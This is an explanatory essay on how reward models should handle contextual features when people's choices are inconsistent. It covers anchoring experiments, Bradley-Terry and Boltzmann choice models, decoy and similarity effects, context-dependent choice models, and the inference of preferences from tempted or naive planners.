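# Which Contextual Features a Reward Model Should Use When People's Choices Are Inconsistent

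## The same option, chosen in one situation and refused in another

A reward model is a function that gives each option a number for how much a person wants it. Engineers fit reward models to human choices or ratings and then use them to train language models, robots and other systems, because few of the things people want from such systems have a ready-made score. But people's choices shift with circumstances such as the wording of a question, the default on a form, the time of day and the other items on the list. A system that learns from those choices needs a rule for which circumstances to take into account, and researchers in machine learning, economics and philosophy disagree about what that rule should be.

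In *Three anchorings*, AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong describes three ways of selling chocolates. In the first, an experimenter asks a buyer whether she would pay a price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then what she would actually pay. Buyers with higher numbers name higher prices. In the second, one seller is ordinarily polite and another is very rude, and Armstrong expects people to pay the polite one more. In the third, one batch of chocolates tastes delicious and the other disgusting, and people pay more for the delicious batch.

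These cases all have the same form as data, because one detail differs between two situations and the price differs with it. Yet almost everyone calls the effect of the number a bias and the effect of taste a preference. Armstrong remarks that nobody argues that people really value prices close to numbers they have just heard. He expects disagreement about the rude seller, since rudeness doesn't change the chocolate, but it may be quite reasonable not to want to give money to someone who has just been unpleasant.

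Armstrong's claims about rudeness and taste are predictions, but the effect of the number is supported by an experiment. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed six products to 55 business students and asked them the social security question about each one. A random device decided whether a student's answer led to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. Those with numbers in the lowest fifth offered $9.55 on average for a box of Belgian chocolates, and those in the highest fifth offered $20.64.

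Researchers dispute how large these effects are. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation and found "very weak anchoring effects", according to their abstract, which the blog post *Replicating anchoring effects* reprints. In *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025) used a much more powerful design to replicate an anchoring study that had reported a 31% rise in bids. They estimated a 3.4% rise, with a confidence interval that includes zero. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in the Data Colada post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that another team's results were consistent with the 2003 study, though the team had interpreted them as a failure to replicate it. Armstrong's point holds even if the effect is small, because someone still has to decide whether a 3% change in price caused by a random number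 belongs in the reward.

### Features that change the want and features that change only the pick

A choice situation is the options on offer together with how, when and to whom someone offers them. A contextual feature is a fact about the choice situation that is not part of the option as first described. If the description was just "a box of chocolates", even the taste is a contextual feature. A contextual feature is reward-relevant if it changes what the person wants, and distorting if it changes what she picks without changing what she wants. Most people take taste to be reward-relevant and the social security number to be distorting, but they disagree about rudeness.

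Calling factors like the number "normatively irrelevant", as Ariely and colleagues do, doesn't explain why they should be ignored. In *What are biases, anyway?*, Armstrong quotes a definition from the paper *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, in which preferences are the choices people would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of self-control. This definition works fairly well for the number, since a buyer with unlimited cognitive abilities would presumably ignore digits that carry no information about chocolate. It doesn't settle whether the seller's rudeness *should* count, because the buyer already knows everything relevant about him and could want to shop elsewhere without lacking self-control or cognitive ability. Armstrong's later model, in *Anchoring vs taste*, separates the two cases by how the buyer represents the situation to herself.

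Machine-learning researchers have made this decision in opposite ways, sometimes in passing. People who compare items in pairs sometimes choose in a circle, preferring the first item to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) attributes such circles to which items appear together, and treats this effect as a distortion of a true underlying ranking. It contrasts this approach with work by Shah and Wainwright and by Heckel and colleagues, in which the circular choices help define the ranking.

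### From choices to numbers

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what she does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They also noticed that the problem has too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes any behaviour optimal. This difficulty arises even when the behaviour is assumed to be optimal, and the chocolate buyer's is not optimal if her social security number affects the price she is willing to pay.

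The same problem arose again on a larger scale with language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that text generation has every component of a reinforcement-learning problem except the reward. No fixed rule determines whether a reply was helpful, so developers show people two replies, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers.

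The usual bridge from such comparisons to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. It takes its name from a paper of 1952, though *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) traces the idea back to Zermelo in 1929. Write r(A) for the reward of option A. The model sets

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches one but never reaches it, so the person may still choose the worse option. Only the difference between the rewards affects the probability, so the example below uses differences. Many papers multiply the difference by a rationality parameter, β, which sets how strongly reward differences affect choices; at β = 0 the person picks at random. This version is the two-option case of Boltzmann choice. The example uses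 β = 1.

If people do not choose in this way, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting the model yields the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones on average, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data. They define closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The procedure therefore always returns a reward, but that reward may not describe anything the person wants.

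### One set of choices and several rewards

Suppose a system records one woman's lunch orders. Option A is a salad and option B is a burger. In situation 0 she orders ahead, in the morning. In situation 1 she orders at the counter at noon, when she is hungry. The two situations are equally common. She picks the salad in 80% of her morning orders and in 20% of her noon orders.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference r(A) − r(B) equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. Those odds are 80 to 20 in the morning, which gives a difference of ln 4, or about +1.39, and 20 to 80 at noon, which gives about −1.39.

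The simplest reward model ignores the situation. She picks the salad in half of all her orders, so the model gives the two lunches a reward difference of 0 and predicts a 50% share for salad at every hour, which is wrong both in the morning and at noon. If the system never recorded the time of day, the error would not show up in the data, because the pooled share is also 50%. The time of day would then be a hidden context, meaning a contextual feature that affected the choice but is missing from the reward model's data. The reward difference also depends on how many of her orders she places in the morning. If 90% were morning orders, the pooled share for salad would be 74% and the reward difference about +1.05, even though her morning and noon preferences were unchanged.

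So let the situation in. There are two places to put it. One is the reward. The other is a bias term, a push towards A that affects the choice but does not count as wanting A:

log-odds of A in a situation = reward difference in that situation + bias in that situation.

Sports statisticians have long used a term of this second kind. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* describes a home-field version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of a home win are the home team's merit minus the visiting team's, plus a fixed advantage for playing at home. The advantage stays out of the merit score because nobody thinks that playing at home makes the team itself better.

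For the lunch orders the possibilities come out as follows. The reward differences and biases are all for salad over burger.

| Treatment of the situation | Reward difference, morning | Reward difference, noon | Bias | Lunch to order for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 0 | none | either |
| Part of the reward | +1.39 | −1.39 | none | salad in the morning, burger at noon |
| Noon is distorting | +1.39 | +1.39 | −2.77 at noon | always salad |
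| Morning is distorting | −1.39 | −1.39 | +2.77 in the morning | always burger |

If noon is distorting, the log-odds at noon are 1.39 − 2.77, or −1.39 allowing for rounding, which matches the 20% she shows. If the morning is distorting, the same calculation with the signs reversed gives her 80% in the morning. Every treatment that uses the situation therefore predicts 80% and 20% exactly, and all have the same average prediction error (the negative log-likelihood per order), about 0.50, compared with 0.69 for the model that leaves the situation out.

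So if someone recorded the situation, the data give a good reason to reject the model that leaves it out, but no reason to choose among the other models. Ten thousand more lunch orders would give a more precise estimate of the sum of reward and bias at each hour, but wouldn't help separate the two. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that favoring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either.

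The choice of treatment matters because a system that orders lunch for her would act differently under each one. Each treatment also fits an ordinary explanation. Perhaps hunger changes what she wants, and a burger at noon is the right lunch for a hungry person. Perhaps hunger overrides her better judgment. Or perhaps the morning order is the distorted one, made to please an imaginary audience, and at noon she eats what she likes.

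Suppose the percentages stay the same, but situation 0 is now a menu with the salad at the top and situation 1 is the same menu with the burger at the top. She takes the salad 80% of the time when it comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second. The natural reading is that she has no preference and tends to take whatever comes first, not that her tastes reverse with the layout. The reward difference is then 0 on both menus, with a bias of +1.39 on the first and −1.39 on the second, which also fits perfectly. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) includes a bias term like this, an advantage for the item that appears first, and keeps it out of the items' scores. That seems right, but the judgment depends on knowing what a menu is, which can't be learned from the percentages.

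### One person who wavers and several people who differ

The lunch example assumed a single person, but real datasets often combine choices from several people. An 80% share for salad might come from one woman who picks it four days in five, or from five people of whom four always pick it and one never does. The formula gives +1.39 in both cases. The woman is inconsistent, at least on the surface, while the five people merely disagree. Fitting a separate reward model to each person would remove the disagreement but would not resolve the woman's inconsistency. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) starts from the observation that the standard method fits one reward function to a whole population of users, who may want different things.

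The chocolate experiment compares different people, since each student has only one social security number. It still supports a conclusion about a single person because, as *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* explains, the numbers are distributed among students at random. Students with high and low numbers should therefore have the same tastes on average, so the same person could evidently have valued an item at $10 or at $30. Without random assignment, the inference is much weaker. If different customers bought the morning salads and the noon burgers, the time of day might not have affected anyone's choice.

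Repeated ratings by one person give more direct evidence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports such ratings from two datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models using reward models. In the PRISM dataset, one annotator rated an exchange in which a user typed "Hello" and the model offered help 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same annotator, about 20% differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. The corresponding figure was 36% for PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, but that count includes pairs of requests that differ in meaning. Among the pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

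Ghafouri and colleagues also doubt that every rating reflects a preference. Of 44 inconsistencies in PRISM where the annotator had rated exactly the same text, they attribute 25 to "non-attitudes", answers from people who had no view and gave a number because the form required one. Choices may therefore vary even when the reward difference is zero. But this diagnosis again depends on a judgement from outside the data about what counts as a preference. The researchers rely on their own sense of which content gives people a reason to care, which is partly why they treat a greeting differently from a question about politics.

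Where to put the situation, then, is a decision that someone makes, and the literature contains five main proposals for making it.

1. Leave context out and treat inconsistency as noise, so that each option has one reward and the randomness in the chooser absorbs the rest.
2. Use context to explain mistakes, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do when they lower the rationality parameter for comparisons that a language model flags as probably biased.
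3. Let the reward itself depend on context, as in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), where the situation can change how much a feature of an option contributes to its reward.
4. Estimate the effect of context that nobody recorded, and give each option a range of possible rewards in place of a single number.
5. Count only the choices that hold in every context, which for the lunch orders means declining to rank salad and burger at all.

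## First answer: leave context out and treat inconsistency as noise

The first answer gives each option a single reward, regardless of the time of day or the length of the menu, and treats any choice the reward doesn't explain as random error. The pooled lunch orders showed how this approach can fail, but the Bradley-Terry model uses it and is popular for good reasons.

One advantage of leaving context out is that the model needs little data. Only differences in reward affect choices, so ten options require nine numbers to estimate. If each option could have a different reward in every possible set of options, ten options would require 4,097 numbers, by the formula in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019). The other options on offer are also only one of many contextual features.

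The noise model also predicts choices that nobody has seen. Seshadri and colleagues imagine a person who, offered a, b and c, picks a 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. If her choices follow one reward per option plus the usual noise, she will pick a over b eight times in nine, even if nobody has offered her that pair. Without that assumption, her choices among the three would fit any percentage for the pair. A system that meets new combinations of options every day has to extrapolate, and this is the simplest way to do it. It also gives the system a single number to maximise, which it can use without first working out the person's situation.

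The best argument for ignoring context is that random error sometimes describes its effect quite well. Suppose a woman tends to pick whatever comes first on the menu. If half the menus put the salad first and half put the other dish first, pooling her choices gives a reward difference of 0 between them, which is right if position only distorts her choice. The noise model produces this result without anyone recording the layout or deciding what it means. But if most of the menus put the salad first, its estimated reward will be too high because of its position. An engineer who shuffles the options therefore doesn't need to record their order. Hunger is harder to randomize, and if it changes what the woman wants, averaging the choices she makes when hungry and when full won't give what she wants at either time.

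### Boltzmann choice and the rationality parameter

Write r(c) for the reward of option c and C for the set of options on offer. Boltzmann choice is the rule

P(c chosen from C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. With two options and β = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The rule derives from work by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 set the probability of choosing an option equal to its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. If desirability is the exponential of reward, Luce's rule becomes Boltzmann choice. Economists derive the same formula differently and call it the multinomial logit. They assume that a person adds a random error to the value of each option, drawn from a slightly lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and then chooses the option with the highest total.

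*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied this form of choice to whole sequences of decisions, such as a route from one place to another. Many probability distributions over routes would match the observed behaviour. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that adds the fewest assumptions beyond that match. Leaving aside chance events along the way, a route's probability under this distribution grows exponentially with its reward. A formula for picking one item from a short list was now being used to pick one path from an enormous number, which causes trouble later.

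*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) went further and applied the rule to almost anything a person does around a robot. If someone switches the robot off when she could have done nothing, the robot can treat her action as a choice between the trajectory it was about to follow and the one that stops here, and infer that she prefers the second. Demonstrations, physical corrections and spoken instructions fit the same scheme once someone has specified what else the person could have done. This adds to the case for the first answer, because all these kinds of evidence can then inform a single reward. Jeon and colleagues also warn that in most of these cases nobody observes the set of alternatives, and a robot that guesses the set wrongly may learn the wrong reward.

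β reflects how far a person's choices fall short of the best available reward on average. If that average shortfall is all we know about her, the maximum-entropy description of her choices is Boltzmann choice, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. With two options one unit of reward apart, someone with β = 1 picks the worse option 27% of the time, so she loses 0.27 units on average. At β = 3, she picks it about 5% of the time. As β approaches infinity, she always takes the best option, so each choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

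What β can't do is reverse a preference. For two options the formula gives

log-odds of A over B = β (r(A) − r(B)).

For the woman's morning orders the left side is +1.39, so r(A) must be greater than r(B), since β isn't negative. For her noon orders it is −1.39, and no non-negative β can produce that from the same rewards. Lowering β can move the prediction from 80% down to 50%, but no further. This limit also applies when β varies from one comparison to the next, as it does under the second answer. A negative β would fit the noon orders, but it would mean that at noon she systematically chooses what she wants less.

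A person's choices can reverse over time even if her reward stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still finding out what is good for her. Her choices follow Boltzmann choice, with β at zero or above, but they depend on her current *estimate* of the reward, which converges on the true reward as she learns. She might take the salad 80% of the time in her first month and 20% in her sixth, though her true reward never changed. The reversal comes entirely from the changing estimate, since Boltzmann choice is not itself a model of learning, as the paper notes. Learning would not explain the lunch orders, in which the woman switches back every morning.

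### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Boltzmann choice makes a strong claim about the other options on offer. Take two options x and y that both appear in a set A, and divide the probability of one by the probability of the other. Both have the same denominator, which cancels:

P(x from A) / P(y from A) = exp(β r(x)) / exp(β r(y)) = exp(β (r(x) − r(y))).

The set A no longer appears, so the odds between x and y are the same in every set that contains both. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding an option to the set also adds a positive term to the denominator, so the share of every existing option must fall.

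The most studied contextual feature is the set of other options, and researchers have documented several ways people violate the condition. In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the existing option it resembles, as when two similar candidates split a vote. In the decoy effect, also called asymmetric dominance, adding an option that is clearly worse than x, but not clearly worse than y, makes people more likely to choose x. In the compromise effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a new one makes it the middle of the range.

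The percentages below are invented to show the size of the discrepancy. The fourth column keeps the old odds, as Boltzmann choice requires.

| Effect | Shares before | New option | Shares after, at the old odds | Shares after, with the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | salad 50, burger 50 | a nearly identical burger | salad 33, burger 33, new burger 33 | salad 50, burger 25, new burger 25 |
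| Decoy | plan 1 50, plan 2 50 | plan 3, worse than plan 1 | plan 1 49, plan 2 49, plan 3 2 | plan 1 60, plan 2 38, plan 3 2 |
| Compromise | small 50, medium 50 | large | small 40, medium 40, large 20 | small 30, medium 50, large 20 |

The decoy row is the hardest for the noise model to explain. Adding an option that hardly anyone takes raises Plan 1's share from 50% to 60%, but under Boltzmann choice, adding an option can only lower Plan 1's share, whatever the rewards and β are.

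### Near-duplicate options

The similarity effect is much more common for robots than on restaurant menus, which rarely list the same burger twice. A robot chooses among paths through space, and every path has countless others that differ from it by a few millimetres.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, give a simple case. A person can walk round an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both paths are equally good, so Boltzmann choice puts 50% on the left. Add two more paths on the right, almost the same as the first. Now there are four equally good paths and Boltzmann choice puts 25% on the left, though nothing about going left has changed. Their alternative, LESS, divides each path's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

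P(path) ∝ exp(reward of the path) / (total similarity of the path to all the available paths).

If three paths on the right count as near-copies of one another, they split half of the weight equally, and the left keeps the other half.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right path around an obstacle in a grid, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same grid with two extra paths on the right. Boltzmann choice predicted that 23% of them would go left, LESS predicted 47.5%, and 41% did. This result differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With only 37 people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that LESS is accurate, and Bobu and colleagues checked how close an agreement they could establish. They could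 show that the observed distribution was within a distance of 0.22 of the LESS prediction, or roughly 16 percentage points in the share going left. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against Boltzmann choice here, but only mild evidence for LESS.

The choice of rule also affects the reward that a robot infers. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice learns too little from a demonstrated path when there are many similar alternatives, and too much when there are few. In simulations, inference worked best when the learner assumed whichever rule had generated the demonstrations. Twelve people then guided a real robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, and the robot had a sample of 100 or fewer possible paths, LESS gave steadier inferences than Boltzmann choice from a single demonstration. With 300 or more paths the advantage vanished,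 and when the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, Boltzmann choice was steadier. Nobody knew these people's true rewards, so the arm experiment measures how consistent the inferences were, not how accurate.

LESS repairs the first answer. A path has the same reward whatever else is available, and only the chooser model (the rule that turns rewards into choices) depends on the neighbouring paths. That seems right, since it would be odd to say that a person wants to go left more because someone has drawn extra paths on the right.

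### Models that let the set of options in

Other researchers let an option's value depend directly on the set of options offered. The most general version replaces r(x) with a utility u(x given C), which can take any value for each option x in each set C. This model can fit any pattern of choices, but it predicts nothing about sets that haven't been offered yet. Useful models are more flexible than the noise model and more constrained than this one.

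Seshadri and colleagues assume that the other options act on x one at a time and that their effects add up. Their context-dependent random utility model is

P(x from C) = exp(Σ u_xz) / Σ exp(Σ u_yz),

where the inner sums run over all the other options z in C, and u_xz measures how much z pushes x up or pulls it down, with x's own appeal folded in. Ten options now require 89 numbers, against nine for the noise model. For larger collections, they give each option two short lists of numbers, one for how it responds to others and one for how it acts on them, and compute u_xz by multiplying the two lists together entry by entry and adding up the products.

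In the invented phone plan example, people are equally likely to choose plan 1 or plan 2 when those are the only options, but the odds become 60 to 38 in favor of plan 1 when plan 3 is added. The model fits this if plan 3's effect on plan 1 exceeds its effect on plan 2 by ln(60/38), or about 0.46.

Because the noise model is a special case of this one, a standard statistical test can compare the two. Seshadri and colleagues applied it to surveys of how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travel to work (5,029 choices) and to shopping centres (3,157 choices), and rejected the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. They also used a task in which people pick which of three nature photographs is least like the other two. The answer is the beach when the other two show mountains, and the mountain when the other two show beaches. A fixed score for each photograph cannot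 capture this, and their model predicted held-out answers much better. But these changes in choice are not mistakes, because the task asks people to compare each photograph with the others.

One of their theorems shows that the choices can't determine the parameters of their model if every choice comes from a set of the same size. This matters for reward models because comparison data for language models often consist entirely of pairs. In such data, any two options appear together in at most one set, so we can't directly check whether their odds depend on what else is on offer. We can only check whether a single set of scores fits all the comparisons. An engineer may find that the noise model fits the pairs well and still not know how people would choose from a longer list.

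Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, work with the features of the options instead of the options themselves, so that their model can handle items it has never seen. In the ordinary version, option i has a list of features x_i, the person has a list of weights θ, and the option's utility is the weighted sum θ·x_i. They add a shift F(C) to the weights:

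utility of i in C = (θ + F(C))·x_i, with F(C) = A x_C.

Here x_C is the average of the features over the set, and A is a table of how much the average level of one feature changes the weight on another.

In their toy example, each restaurant has three features: price, speed of service and wine list. When the options are expensive on average, the diner cares less about speed and more about wine. Steak Deluxe has features (1, 0, 1) and Château Caviar has (1, −3, 2). With the base weights (−1, 1, 1), Steak Deluxe leads by 2, and a diner offered just these two would choose it 88% of the time. But both restaurants are expensive, so the weights shift to (−1, 0, 2). Château Caviar then leads by 2, and the diner would choose it 88% of the time. A shift in the weights can therefore reverse which restaurant the diner is more likely to choose, which no change in β can do.

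On real data the effects were common but often small. All thirteen datasets on how people form links in social networks showed significant effects, as did four of the seven on other choices. For 276,593 hotel bookings on Expedia, the shift raised the model's probability for the booked hotel by an average of about 0.7% (a geometric mean calculated from the paper's likelihoods). For 4,654 choices among hypothetical cars, the increase was about 15%. For sushi the effect was statistically significant, but the model ranked held-out choices no better than the noise model did.

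The inconsistency in the hotel data could also come from several people who disagree rather than one person who wavers. To test this, Tomlinson and Benson fitted a mixed logit, a model with several groups of customers, each with fixed weights and no context effects. Such a mixture violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives in the pooled data even though nobody in it does. When they ranked the hotels from most to least likely, the one booked was on average 38.6% of the way down the list under the noise model, 38.0% with the shift in weights, and 32.0% with the mixture. But the overall likelihood, fitted on all the data, favoured the shift over the mixture, so neither explanation is clearly better. The sets of hotels also weren't random. People choose more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer have high star ratings, but someone who wants luxury presumably searches where the luxury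 hotels are. Tomlinson and Benson call their findings correlational.

The most general of these models comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*. They write the utility of option j in set S as a sum of terms of increasing order:

u_j(S) = v_j + Σ v_j(k) + Σ v_j(k, l) + …

The first term is the option's own appeal, the next sum covers the effect of each other option k, the one after that covers pairs of other options, and so on. The term v_j(k) is positive when k is a decoy that helps option j and negative when k is a similar rival. A compromise effect is a positive v_j(k, l), where k and l are the two extremes. A neural network estimates the terms from the options' features. Each layer averages information over the whole set and uses the average to adjust each option's representation, which adds one order of interaction. An engineer can therefore limit the complexity of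 the effects in advance by choosing the number of layers.

The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on held-out choices, where lower is better. The last column shows the difference as the typical rise in the probability assigned to the person's choice.

| Dataset | Noise model | DeepHalo | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings, one hotel | 0.774 | 0.748 | 3% |
| Bay Area trips to shops | 1.726 | 1.526 | 22% |
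| Bay Area trips to work | 0.948 | 0.807 | 15% |
| London travel | 0.864 | 0.643 | 25% |
| Expedia hotels | 2.624 | 2.526 | 10% |

These gains are real, but not all of them come from context. On the London data, Zhang and colleagues also tried RUMnet, a neural model that gives each option a flexible score and ignores the rest of the set. It reached 0.683, about four fifths of the improvement. On Expedia it achieved about half. In those cases, much of the error that seemed to come from leaving out context came from describing the options and the people poorly. The Bay Area comparisons used no features, so they can't separate these two causes. The options open to a traveller there also depend on who she is, and someone who can't drive may differ in many other ways from someone who can.

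High-order effects mattered little on the Bay Area shopping trips. A version of DeepHalo restricted to second-order interactions fitted almost exactly as well as the full version (1.534 against 1.533 on the training data). An earlier model with only one-at-a-time effects, like Seshadri and colleagues', had already achieved most of the improvement over the noise model.

### What a decoy effect is evidence of

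Even if decoys do change what people choose, the person building the reward model still has to decide whether plan 1 is worth more to the buyer when plan 3 is on the page.

Most writers on choice treat the decoy effect as an error. All the prices are on the page and plan 3 doesn't change the terms of plans 1 and 2, so its presence shouldn't affect the choice between them. On this view, the decoy is a distorting feature like the social security number, and the extra share it brings to plan 1 belongs in a bias term.

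Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer a more charitable account. A buyer has a definite value for each option but can't read it off directly. She gets only noisy impressions of which of two options is better, and the impression is clearer when the comparison is easy. How easy it is depends on the ratio

(difference in overall value) / (sum of the differences on each attribute, ignoring signs).

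If one option is better on every attribute, there is nothing to trade off and the ratio is 1. If large advantages and large disadvantages nearly cancel, the ratio is close to 0.

Their paper uses three phone plans as an example. Plan 1 costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, plan 2 costs $32 plus $1.60, and plan 3 costs $10.95 plus $4.45. A buyer who uses 12 gigabytes a month would pay $52.40, $51.20 and $64.35, so plan 2 is the best for her by a small margin. But the ratio for plans 1 and 2 is only 0.03, because she has to weigh a $21 difference in the fixed fee against a $22.20 difference in data charges. Comparing plan 1 with plan 3 is almost effortless, at 0.99, since plan 3 saves her five cents on the fixed fee but adds $12 in data charges. Comparing plan 2 with plan 3 falls between these in difficulty, at 0.24.

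So the buyer is confident that plan 1 is better than at least one other plan, and less confident about how plan 2 compares with either of the others. An extreme case shows why this tips her towards plan 1. Suppose she knows that plan 1 is better than plan 3 and has no idea where plan 2 ranks. Plan 2 could be first, second or third, and plan 1 is ahead of it in two of those three rankings. If she started with no reason to favour any ranking, plan 1 is a sensible bet, although in this case it is wrong by $1.20 a month. Shubatt and Yang prove a general version of this result. When two options are hard enough to compare with each other, an inferior third option shifts choice towards whichever of the two is easier to compare with the third.

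The evidence for their account is strong in the areas where they tested it and indirect for decoys. When people faced the same choice between two options more than once, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the comparisons the researchers' measure ranked hardest than on those it ranked easiest. In a second group of experiments, people put prices on lotteries and delayed payments. As the theory predicts, several well-known biases disappeared or reversed when the researchers changed what people had to compare the options with. For decoys, they rely on effects that earlier researchers documented. A direct test would be to print the monthly bill next to each plan. If decoys work by making up for a hard comparison, the effect should disappear once buyers can see that the bills are $52.40 and $51.20. If people are simply drawn to whatever is visibly better than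 the option beside it, the effect might well survive.

The two accounts agree about the reward. In Shubatt and Yang's model, the decoy changes what the buyer believes about the plans' values but not the values themselves, so it is a distorting feature even though she responds to it reasonably. The accounts differ on what to do with the data. If decoys exert a fixed pull, an engineer can estimate it and subtract it. If they matter only where the buyer can't tell which plan is better, the size of the correction varies with the options, and her choice from the three-plan page carries little information about plans 1 and 2 in the first place. Shubatt and Yang's model also implies that choices between two options are noisy but not biased, which favours the pairwise comparisons that reward models usually learn from. Longer menus don't always mislead, however, since, as Amartya Sen argued, a choice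 can reasonably depend on the menu.

The engineer still has to make this decision when using a model that predicts choices from the whole set. Zhang and colleagues tested one such model, DeepHalo, on an invented drinks market in which people first decide whether they want a cola and then almost always prefer Pepsi to Coke. When only Coke and 7-Up are available, each gets 50% of the market. When Pepsi is added, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up stays at 50%. DeepHalo correctly recovers a large negative effect of Pepsi on Coke relative to 7-Up. But by construction, no customer wants Coke less than before. Those who wanted a cola have found one they like better, so a system buying drinks for them should follow their new choice. The phone buyer's move to plan 1 appears in the model as the same kind of term, but a system buying for her should ignore it and get plan 2.

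## Second answer: use context to explain mistakes

The phone buyer wants the cheapest plan whether or not plan 3 is on the page, and only her chance of picking it changes. The second answer assumes that she is typical and that people's wants are fairly stable, so when their choices shift with the situation, the chooser model should account for the shift. Each option keeps a single reward, as under the first answer, but the system uses the time of day or the menu to infer how a person's choice may have differed from what they wanted.

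A system built this way can serve someone better than one that only repeats her own choices back to her. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict her behaviour well and still be wrong about what she values. Boltzmann choice would make this error because it assumes that people choose the option they prefer more often than the alternative, whereas a chooser model that describes her specific mistake can infer that she prefers to quit. Such a model still assumes that she has a stable preference and that the mistake makes her act against it, which defenders of the fifth answer doubt.

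### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues use a small grid of streets with two identical doughnut shops, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Alice, who is looking for lunch, takes the shortest route to the cafe but stops at the second doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Her path makes no sense as a plan, because she would have gone to the first doughnut shop, which was slightly closer, if she had wanted a doughnut, and would have walked on if she had wanted the cafe. A chooser model that allows only random error can explain her path only as a large error.

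Their alternative uses hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impatience in which a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for only

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value. The constant k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so she takes $100 today. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days like $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, she takes the $100 after all.

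Discounting alone doesn't settle how someone plans, because a plan depends on what she expects her later self to do. Evans and colleagues write the value of taking action a in situation s, seen from a distance of d steps, as

value(a, s, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of the next action at distance d + 1.

U is the undiscounted reward, and the person picks actions by Boltzmann choice over these values. A *Naive* planner assumes her later self will weigh rewards as she weighs them now, from a distance. A *Sophisticated* planner knows her later self will choose with the delay reset to zero.

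An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, which is how Evans and colleagues represent tempting food. A doughnut gives 6 and then −2, for a total of 4, and the cafe gives 2 and then 10, for a total of 12. The first doughnut shop is two steps from the start, the second is three, and the cafe is five. A six-step detour reaches the cafe without passing a doughnut shop. The example uses k = 1.

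| Option | Value seen from the start | Value seen from the second shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop | 1.50 | – |
| Second doughnut shop | 1.10 | 5.00 |
| Cafe by the short route | 1.76 | 3.17 |
| Cafe by the detour | 1.54 | – |

Alice is Naive. She sets off for the cafe because 1.76 is the highest value in the first column, but at the shop door she goes in because 5.00 is higher than 3.17. Beth wants the same things but is Sophisticated. She foresees that the short route would end in a doughnut, which is worth 1.10 to her now. That leaves the first shop at 1.50 and the detour at 1.54, so she takes the detour.

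If we ignore random error, an observer who knows everything in this example except the cafe's later reward can use Alice's lapse to infer a lower and an upper bound on that reward. If it were below about 8.2, Alice would have gone straight to the first doughnut shop, and if it were above about 17.3, she would have walked past the second.

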